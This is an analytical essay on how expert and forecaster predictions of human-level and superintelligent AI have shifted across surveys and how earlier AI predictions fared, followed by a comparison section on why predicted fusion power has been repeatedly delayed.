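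The big change in the forecasts came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Grace and colleagues put it at 13 years. It is 12 years by Portfolio's dates, because the 2022 result appears as 2059 in some places and 2060 in others. The date for the full automation of labor moved further, from 2164 to 2116.

The 13-year shift reflects a modest change in probabilities. The combined forecast from 2023 passes 50% in 2047 and reaches 80% in 2110. A straight line between those points gives 56% for 2060, and the true figure is probably closer to 60%, since the curve rises more slowly as time goes on. In 2022 the figure for 2060 was 50%. The researchers as a group had therefore become perhaps six to ten percentage points more confident about 2060, and because the curve is fairly flat there, that was enough to move the 50% date by 13 years. For the same reason, any future shift to later dates will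 look larger than the change in probability behind it.

The obvious cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, followed by GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers already knew about language models, but few had seen one that could hold a conversation on nearly any subject. Another possible cause is that AI Impacts expanded its mailing list from two conferences to five conferences and a journal. The wording can't be responsible, because AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical. That consistency also makes the shift more trustworthy than either date. The two ways of asking about HLMI gave answers 17 years apart in 2023, but AI Impacts used both in both years, so most of that error should cancel out when the two years are compared.

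The 2024 survey moved the forecast for HLMI another five years earlier and the forecast for full automation 18 years earlier, to 2098. AI Impacts published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". The organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%. The five-year shift is small enough that a slightly different set of volunteers could account for some of it. But both forecasts have moved earlier in two surveys running, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

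### Answers about superintelligence itself

Surveys have rarely asked researchers about superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median 75% chance that it would follow within thirty years of HLMI, as that survey defined it, but the median varied widely between groups. It was 90% among people at the AGI conferences, 50% among the highly cited authors, and 60% among those at a conference on the philosophy of AI, many of whom were critical of claims about easy progress.

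Müller and Bostrom's thirty years to superintelligence start when a machine can do most professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' 2042 is for a more demanding milestone, when machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. By then, machines may have been superintelligent for years, so adding thirty years to 2042 would not give a sound forecast of superintelligence.

In 2016, AI Impacts asked some respondents about the intelligence explosion argument that, once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

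In the same survey, the median respondent gave an 80% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within thirty years of HLMI, but only a 20% chance that it would do so within two. Many researchers may have expected AI to transform science but doubted that it would do so quickly.

Researchers who have thought about automating AI research now more often take an intelligence explosion for granted. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating their field. They disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. Interviews with a small group can't show how common a view is, and someone willing to discuss an explosion may still think it unlikely.

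Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the most recent poll on superintelligence, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews defined superintelligence as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, which is close to Bostrom's definition. About 6% of respondents said it already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25 years. Those answers cover only about 40% of the group, so we can't work out the median from them.

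The poll's answers on AGI are more complete. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. By that definition, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI between about 2029 and 2031. Yet 52% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Some of them must have expected the breakthrough soon, because 66% of all respondents said AGI was already here or would arrive within five years.

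A poll of 103 people is weak evidence compared with a survey of thousands. Also, 6% of respondents think superintelligence already exists, so some probably took the word to mean a system that is superb at many tests, which is much less than Bostrom meant.

### Which researchers expect it sooner

Where researchers come from has made the most consistent difference to their forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found that in 2016, researchers from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. By 2023, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected it only 11 years sooner than everyone else. The comparison groups differ, so we can't say exactly how much the gap has narrowed. Nobody has explained the gap. Asian and North American researchers read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so a gap of 44 years suggests that much of what went into these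 forecasts was not technical knowledge.

Eminence seems to matter less. In the 2023 survey, researchers' citation counts made no significant difference to the dates they gave. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the group of most cited authors gave the same median date as the members of the Greek association.

Experts' forecasts don't seem to depend much on which methods they favor. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, partly to see whether people who think AI needs a body would expect a longer wait. They found no relevant correlation. The groups also chose much the same methods, except that 46% of people at the AGI conferences chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), while none of the highly cited authors did.

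The difference between universities and companies is harder to measure, because researchers in industry answer surveys less often and the leading companies now publish less. The contrast is clearest with the heads of those companies. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel (LEAP) expects much less progress than they do. The public expects less still, predicting slower progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's questions. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

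### Forecasting panels and Metaculus

In April and May 2026, LEAP's members gave new dates for AGI, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute defined AGI as an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

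The 2050 date is conditional, so it overstates the experts' confidence. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and a 50% chance only by a date some years later. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, and experts who disagree about whether today's AI counts as AGI may be slow to agree about its successors.

Superforecasters seem to have raised their estimates a lot since 2022. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that year, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Part of the change may come from differences in the questions, since the tournament did not use LEAP's definition or its test of agreement among panelists.

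Generalists used to be more cautious than specialists. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study on whether the pace of AI progress would soon triple, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is less than a tripling and applies to only one company.

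On LEAP's shorter-range questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the public 2037. The groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were closer together. METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5, and the public 3.

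The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. The horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027 at that rate, or in early 2027 if it doubled every four months. To arrive at 2030, the experts must have expected a sharp slowdown or answered each question without checking it against the other. Naam estimates from general test scores that OpenAI's best model would already have managed about nine hours on METR's kind of task in the autumn of 2026. If he is right, the model passed the panel's December forecast within six months of the panel making it.

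For this reason, long-range answers from the same people deserve some caution. LEAP's members also disagree widely with one another. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. These problems are among the most famous open questions in mathematics.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026, the median forecast of about 1,900 people for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To qualify, a single system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with expert judges, assemble a model car, and score highly on a wide range of exam and programming questions. The median for "weakly general" AI, which requires only a text-based version of the conversation and a few easier tasks such as learning an old video game, was August 2028.

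In October 2025, Metaculus's date for the first general system was June 2033, and over the next nine months it moved eight months earlier. This was a smaller change than the AI Futures Project made over the same period. Different definitions explain some of the 18-year gap between Metaculus's 2032 and LEAP's 2050, though probably not all of it. A system could pass every test on Metaculus's list and still be a worse lawyer than the top tenth of lawyers. Metaculus also lets anyone forecast, and people who expect AGI soon are probably more willing to spend time on the question.

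### How old the answers are

AI Impacts published its December 2024 survey 21 months later, in September 2026. Respondents had answered before *AI 2027* came out and before AI agents could do research tasks lasting several hours. The survey's figure of 2042 was still the newest from a large survey of researchers when it was published, so readers who see it in a headline will naturally take it for current opinion.

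The other results are more recent, but they also predate METR's report of 5 November 2026. By then, LEAP's answers were six months old, the Metaculus dates more than three months old, and the Cybernews poll about four weeks old. The evidence since then consists of individual experts changing their minds. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) describes experts who say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Reporters are more likely to write about experts who have changed their minds than about a researcher whose median forecast is still 2045.

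A new survey would probably show earlier dates, since researchers' forecasts moved so much after ChatGPT. How much earlier is hard to guess, because anyone could try ChatGPT, but researchers who doubt the speedup can't check it. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's report before publication, and most of the people on AI Impacts' mailing list work outside the companies where the speedup is supposed to be happening.

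## How earlier predictions about AI turned out

It is too early to check survey answers about 2042, but the dates in many older predictions about AI have passed. The famous predictions from the 1950s and 1960s were too early, some by decades. In recent years forecasters have more often predicted dates that were too late, and AI has passed specific tests before they expected.

### The founders' predictions

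In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed the summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) called for ten people to spend two months finding out how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The researchers expected "a significant advance" on "one or more of these problems", which is less than people remember them promising. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless cites the proposal as hype.

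The 1955 Dartmouth proposal was less accurate about computers. It acknowledged that the machines of the time might be too slow to imitate the brain's higher functions, but said the main obstacle was that people couldn't program them well enough. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, notes that a Samsung phone is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, a leading computer of the late 1950s. Today's AI needs far more computing power than a phone has.

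Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the sentence to Simon's *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. The twenty years therefore ended in 1980 or 1985, and the prediction was wrong in either case.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also said that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. That remark qualifies his forecast about jobs more than his forecast about what machines could do. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to operate and leave him the typing, and people could likewise keep jobs that machines were able to do. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be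 world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The mathematician I. J. Good came closest to forecasting superintelligence itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. No one did, but "more probable than not" could mean 55%, and giving 55% to an event that doesn't happen isn't a terrible mistake.

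Good also guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, or between 13 and 30. In 1962 he predicted that the resulting explosion in science would come in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. The milestones differ a little, but his estimated wait grew from 20 years in 1959 to 24 in 1970.

Marvin Minsky, one of the four researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, his prediction had failed by 1997. In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and, in an interview published in 1997, said the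 quotation was made up.

There are good reasons to believe Minsky. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could travel around the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said that many of the article's direct quotations were made up or taken badly out of context. Minsky was certainly an optimist, but this prediction shouldn't count against him.

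These men also weren't typical. Muehlhauser reports that in Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected a machine with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42% expected it to take more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom give the first figure as 18%. Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Most early publications in the field gave no date.

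### What they had underestimated, and what it cost

Many of the first researchers believed that great chess playing contained the essence of intelligence, so a machine that mastered chess would soon master other intellectual tasks. They also expected to learn within a few years how people think. But Burck explained in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964) that people often can't say how they recognize a pattern, and programmers then had to specify a method before a machine could follow it.

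Early programs succeeded on simplified problems, and researchers took this as a first step towards general ability. On larger problems, the number of possibilities grew too quickly for the programs to search them. Danny Hillis visited the AI laboratory at MIT in 1974, when it was growing explosively, and wondered whether general intelligence might be near. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that".

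Governments cut funding after early predictions about AI failed. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no useful machine translation of scientific text and expected none soon, and the government cancelled all its funding for such projects. In 1973 a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end its support for AI research at all but two universities. The American defense research agency DARPA cut its spending at about the same time. However, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of practical applications kept money coming in.

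The next wave of excitement, in the 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job, such as configuring a computer order. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks few people then expected human-level AI soon, and one search found only three individual predictions of it from between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers made most of their promises of human-level machines in the first fifteen years or so after Dartmouth. The failure of those promises made later researchers careful, so such promises haven't come in every decade since.

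### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tried to replace anecdotes like these with data. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the year with a 50% chance if someone gave one. He used dates for superintelligence or for somewhat less than human-level AI without adjusting them.

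Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions most often put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. Another 15 predictions, which had already failed, showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. They also found little support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

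The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. It had a column for how people had arrived at their predictions, and one possible entry was "expert authority", roughly meaning that the prediction rested on an expert's judgment without further reasons. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used that entry to identify the experts, and they agreed with her that this was a mistake. An AI researcher who used a model could therefore be counted as an amateur, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Good, Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both groups.

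AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and doubtful entries from the collection and added some missing predictions, which left 65. It then grouped the people who made them by occupation. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median date of 2033 for researchers working specifically on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it, so these differences don't show that the experts know more.

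The well-known cluster of predictions about twenty years ahead partly held up when Armstrong recounted them by group. He found that 54% of the AGI researchers' predictions and 47% of the futurists' lay 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. He still saw a clear tendency toward that range in every group but the last, though he called the data incredibly sparse. The cluster doesn't prove that AI is forever twenty years away, as people often assume. That would require predictions to give the same wait decade after decade, and most of these were made within twenty years of one another. A 2010 forecast of AI in twenty years isn't due until 2030.

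All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years. If the six were independent, this would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, but people in so small a field influenced one another. The collection also suggests that people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey.

### Predictions that came too late

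In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of how well AI would do on several tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025. AI also beat the forecast on a broad exam of academic knowledge, but it fell short of the forecast on a test of recognizing images altered to cause mistakes.

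A year later, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters estimated a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top competition for school students, by 2025. Experts estimated 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases, so a single miss could be bad luck. But the same people had also underestimated AI's progress on written tests, including MATH, even though they knew that scores on it had recently jumped.

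The AI Impacts surveys contain similar cases. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected that AI could write a good high-school history essay by 2026, and language models were doing that by 2023. In the 2023 survey, by Grace and colleagues, the combined answers gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Proving publishable mathematical theorems was among the other six. In 2026, the newest models produced the hundreds of mathematical results that Christiano cites. The models may not have met the survey's full definition, which requires an AI to routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for top journals, but few respondents can have expected them to come so close by then.

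These surveys are hard to score properly because they count a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it in under a year, whether or not the laboratory tries, and outsiders can't easily check that. Researchers in the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks dated in 2016 and for three of the four occupations, including truck driving. By their estimates, many of the 2016 dates were too early rather than too cautious.

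LEAP's panel may have made the same kind of error in its forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026, since Naam's estimate for the autumn was already far higher. This can't be confirmed without METR's own measurement.

### The forecasts for 2025

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected forecasts from 413 people at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. The participants predicted AI benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion for the coming year. Eli Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

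The median participant in the forecasting contest expected AI to beat people at every cognitive task by 2030. Lifland writes that, on a naive reading, the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts suggests the world is roughly on track for that date. But participants who expected it by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so the contest gives little reason to prefer either group's dates.

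People at the AI Futures Project did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. But Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, which tests AI on research engineering, because they overestimated progress. This error matters more than most, since their dates for superintelligence depend on AI learning to do AI research. By November 2026 the group had also underestimated progress, when METR found a speedup at Anthropic that was very unlikely under the group's model.

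### What the record supports

Until a machine reaches human level, a forecast of human-level AI can be proved wrong only if its date was too early. If AGI arrives in 2028, a forecast of 2100 will turn out to be 72 years too late, but nobody can show that today. So all the failed forecasts on record would have predicted AI too early even if forecasters had no bias. Good and Simon were still wrong, but a long list of such failures is weaker evidence of bias than it appears.

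Such lists are also selective. The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI collects 34 predictions and marks all 20 whose deadlines have passed as incorrect. It includes the quotation that Minsky denied, and it leaves out people who wrongly predicted that AI would not do something. People who believe in fast progress are selective too, and they retell the stories about MATH and the Olympiad because those results were so surprising. The fairest evidence comes from sets of questions that were published in advance and scored in full. Forecasters make smaller errors on these, overestimating progress on some questions and underestimating it on others.

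Early forecasts such as Simon's gave dates that were too soon, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that general intelligence will arrive by a certain year. Recent surprises such as Minerva also make it unwise to plan on AI failing a particular test for another five years. But neither justifies adding twenty years to today's forecasts or subtracting a few.

Passing a test can show less than people hoped. Simon's generation expected a chess champion to be close to a general intelligence, but Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. The models that now excel at mathematics can do far more than Deep Blue could, but nobody has shown how broadly their mathematical skill will carry over to research.

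## Why fusion power is late

In August 1955, the month McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed their workshop on artificial intelligence, the physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. In his speech, reprinted in IAEA (2008), he predicted that within two decades people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. Seventy-one years later, no power station runs on fusion.

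### What a fusion plant has to do

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, as the sun does. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which takes a temperature of about 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons, and it cools quickly if it touches a wall. Many machines use magnets to keep the plasma away from the wall. The most successful of these is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that Soviet physicists developed. Another method uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so fast that it fuses before it flies apart.

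The fuel has to be hot, dense and well insulated at the same time. Physicists combine these requirements in the triple product, *n* × *T* × *τ*, where *n* is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic meter, *T* is their temperature, and *τ* is the energy confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if the heating stopped. A plasma half as dense will do just as well if it holds its heat twice as long. But Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, warn that temperature can't be traded against the other two in this way.

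People also use "gain" in more than one sense. Scientific gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that goes into heating the fuel. At Q = 1, the fuel releases as much energy as it received. A power plant needs a much higher Q, because lasers and magnets use far more energy than reaches the fuel, and turbines convert less than half of the heat into electricity. Whole-plant gain compares the electricity a plant produces with the electricity it uses. Even a plant with a good whole-plant gain would fail commercially if its electricity cost five times as much as electricity from neighboring plants. In an earlier version of *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2021) call the conditions for gain only one of many equally important factors in whether a design will ever be commercially viable.

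### What people promised

According to TIME's *The Atomic Future*, Bhabha predicted useful electric power from fusion by 1975. His reasoning was that Enrico Fermi had built the first fission reactor less than fifteen years earlier, and fission power stations were already on the way. Some scientists thought the prediction highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted that it was conservative.

A page by the IAEA defends Bhabha by saying that, within twenty years, tokamaks did confine a hot plasma that gave off neutrons, a sign of fusion. This is too generous, because Bhabha also said that once his prediction came true, the world's energy problem would "truly have been solved forever". The laboratory plasmas of the 1970s didn't solve it.

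Other physicists were much more cautious. At a second Geneva conference in 1958, governments lifted the secrecy around fusion and learned that every country was stuck on the same problems. Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, thought fusion power was possible but didn't believe it would have practical importance in the twentieth century. The British physicist Peter Thonemann expected to wait ten years to learn whether fusion could generate electricity at all, and another ten to learn whether the electricity was worth having. John Lawson, who had worked out the conditions for gain, later said he had known he wouldn't see fusion power in his lifetime.

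The most detailed promise is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). It set out five possible programs, called Logics, each with a different date. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and run from 1978 until the first demonstration plant starts up.

| Program | Funding | Demonstration plant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | An arbitrary level of basic research | Perhaps never | Not given |
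| Logic II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Ample but reasonably limited | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Money a secondary concern | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | All reasonable requests met at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic IV would cost less than Logic II, although it is about ten years faster, because the government would pay for fewer years of staff and operations.

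The plan's dates were forecasts that depended on funding and technical progress. The planners assumed that physics and engineering would advance well enough to justify each new machine. Congress's auditors at the GAO were less confident in 1979. They described fusion as still in basic research and said it was premature to assume that scientists had identified all the problems.

### Was it always thirty years away?

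According to an old joke, fusion is thirty years away and always will be. In *Fusion power's future*, the physicist Turchi (2022), drawing on sixty years in the field, recalls that the wait grew as the programs aged. When they were ten years old, the reactor was ten years away, and when they were thirty years old, it was thirty years away. American plans roughly fit this pattern. The main case in the 1976 plan put a demonstration plant 22 years away, and by 1990 planners were aiming for the 2020s, 30 to 35 years away.

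In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023), Takeda, Keeley and Managi tried to measure the expected wait for fusion from 45 publications that appeared between 1986 and 2022. They conclude that it was 19.3 years thirty years ago, 28.3 years twenty years ago, 27.8 years ten years ago, and 17.8 years now. These numbers appear to come from their curve for the first demonstration plant. On their curve for commercial plants, the expected wait peaked at 53 years in 2001.

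The decimals suggest far more precision than the data support. The review counts jokes as forecasts, so an engineer's remark that fusion had been fifty years away since he was a boy became a forecast of fifty years. It also counts a book written to dispel the idea that fusion is always fifty years away. Only one of the entries about a demonstration plant dates from before 2000, and it says that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", so the figure for thirty years ago rests on almost no evidence. Straight lines through the data show no significant trend for either kind of plant. Curved lines fit significantly better than chance, but the data still include the jokes.

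Takeda and colleagues admit that their review isn't systematic. Takeda is also chief strategist of a fusion company, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*, which gives him a reason to like the result, though it doesn't make him wrong. The review does make it plausible that people became gloomier in the 1990s and more hopeful after 2010, but it doesn't show whether the hopeful ones are right.

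### A fast trend that stopped

The triple product is a better record of progress, because experimenters measured it. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported surprisingly high temperatures in their T-3 tokamak. The next year, British physicists used a new laser technique in Moscow to confirm the result, and Western laboratories immediately began designing their own tokamaks. The table uses the data that Wurzel and Hsu collected, with T-3's triple product set to 1.

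| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (T-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 1 |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 160 |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 6,000 |
| 1991 | JET, Europe | 30,500 |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 39,500 |
| 2023 | JET | 7,000 |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, international | 370,000 |

From 1969 to 1995 the record doubled about every 1.7 years on average. It doubled about every 14 months until 1984, and then only about every four years. The doubling stopped after 1995, and TFTR still holds the tokamak record 31 years later.

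According to the 2008 foreword to the IAEA booklet, the triple product had doubled every 1.8 years since the invention of the tokamak. But the record had been set 13 years earlier, in 1995. If the doubling had continued, tokamaks would have reached ITER's projected level in about 2001.

Tokamak research still made progress after 1995. TFTR had set its triple product record with extremely hot plasma, and two years later JET reached a higher scientific gain without beating that record. In 2023 JET produced 69 megajoules of fusion energy in one experiment, more than any machine before it, though that is only about 19 kilowatt-hours and the gain was only 0.37. Its operators wanted longer pulses and practice for ITER, not a new triple product record. But a power plant needs a triple product well above TFTR's, and no later tokamak has come closer.

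### Four explanations

One explanation is that the physics was much harder than people expected. This accounts well for the failure of Bhabha's forecast. In the 1950s and 1960s, plasmas escaped their magnetic fields, and heat leaked away so fast that nearly every doughnut-shaped machine performed badly. Dale Meade, who helped to run TFTR, writes in the IAEA booklet that the problem came back in the early 1980s, when physicists heated tokamak plasmas more strongly and the plasmas held their heat less well. In 1982 physicists at ASDEX, a German tokamak, found by chance a state that held heat better, and others soon copied it. Planners would have struggled to put either the setback or the discovery in a schedule.

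Physics is a weaker explanation for the delay since 1995. By then the large tokamaks had briefly come within a factor of ten of the density and confinement time that a power plant needs. Physicists knew roughly what the next machine should look like, but no one had built it.

Supporters of fusion usually blame a lack of money, and they have a good case. By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion, in 1990 dollars. On the 1976 estimates, the whole effort up to a demonstration plant would have cost about $36 billion in the same dollars. The country had therefore spent less than a third of the total, whereas on the Logic III schedule it would have spent more than half. Given that shortfall, it is not surprising that there was no plant in 1998.

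But this doesn't show that the full budget would have produced one. The plan came from people who worked for the fusion program or advised it, and who had an interest in telling Congress that money would buy results. They also expected TFTR, the first tokamak meant to burn tritium, to start up in mid-1981. Congress paid for TFTR, and it started up in the early 1980s, but it didn't burn an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium until 1993. The later and more difficult machines probably wouldn't all have been on time.

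The size of the machines made both problems worse. Larger plasmas hold their heat longer, so each generation of tokamaks was bigger than the last. The generation that included TFTR and JET was about ten times as large as the one before. Each machine cost around $500 million but took only about six years to build. The next step was too expensive for one country. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed a joint machine in 1985 and design work on ITER began in 1988, but the partners didn't agree on a site in France until 2005, so twenty years passed before anyone started building. Fusion researchers learn mainly from their newest machine, so they can't learn quickly when the machines come forty years apart.

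The last explanation is that nobody needed fusion badly enough. Fusion electricity is the same product as electricity from coal, gas or uranium, so its value depends on what those cost. The American fusion budget rose sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, and TFTR came out of that period. Oil became cheap again in the 1980s, and the United States never adopted one of the faster schedules. The timing fits, though budgets shrink for many reasons. Weak demand would have delayed fusion mostly by reducing its funding, so it is more a cause of the funding shortage than a separate explanation.

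Recent events support this view. Technology companies now want huge amounts of electricity for their data centers, and fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion from private investors in the first eight months of 2026. That is more than in all of 2025, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*, a Romanian summary of a *Financial Times* article.

Roughly speaking, physics explains why there was no fusion plant in 1975, and money and slow construction explain most of the delay since the 1990s.

 

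### Where fusion stands in late 2026

Only one machine, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, has released more fusion energy than went into its fuel. It fires lasers at fuel pellets, and in December 2022 it reached a scientific gain of 1.5. Wurzel and Hsu report that by May 2025 eight of its shots had exceeded a gain of 1, and that the best had reached 4.13.

NIF is still a long way from whole-plant gain. If a plant could turn 40% of all its heat into electricity, including the heat from the laser light, a gain of 4.13 would yield about two units of electricity for each unit of light. The plant would break even only if its laser turned about half of the electricity it used into light, and NIF's laser falls far short of that. NIF is a research facility and has no turbine. Antena 3 reports that no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its installation uses.

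ITER is an experiment and will not supply power to a grid. In 2008 Meade thought the world could demonstrate the feasibility of fusion energy by 2025. Wurzel and Hsu updated their dates after ITER announced a new schedule in 2024, and they now list its projected performance for 2039.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company founded in 2018, hopes to get there sooner with a smaller tokamak called SPARC. Its superconducting magnets produce a stronger field, which can make up for a smaller plasma. On Wurzel and Hsu's figures, SPARC should reach nearly eight times TFTR's triple product. Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan's Fujikura* (2026) reports that SPARC is nearly complete and due to switch on in 2027, and that the company expects to connect a power plant in Virginia to the grid in the early 2030s. If SPARC works, it will end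 the long gap since the last tokamak record and weaken the idea that progress requires ever larger machines.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) has also announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of the Virginia plant's design. Papers can reveal mistakes in a design, but not how often the finished plant will break down.

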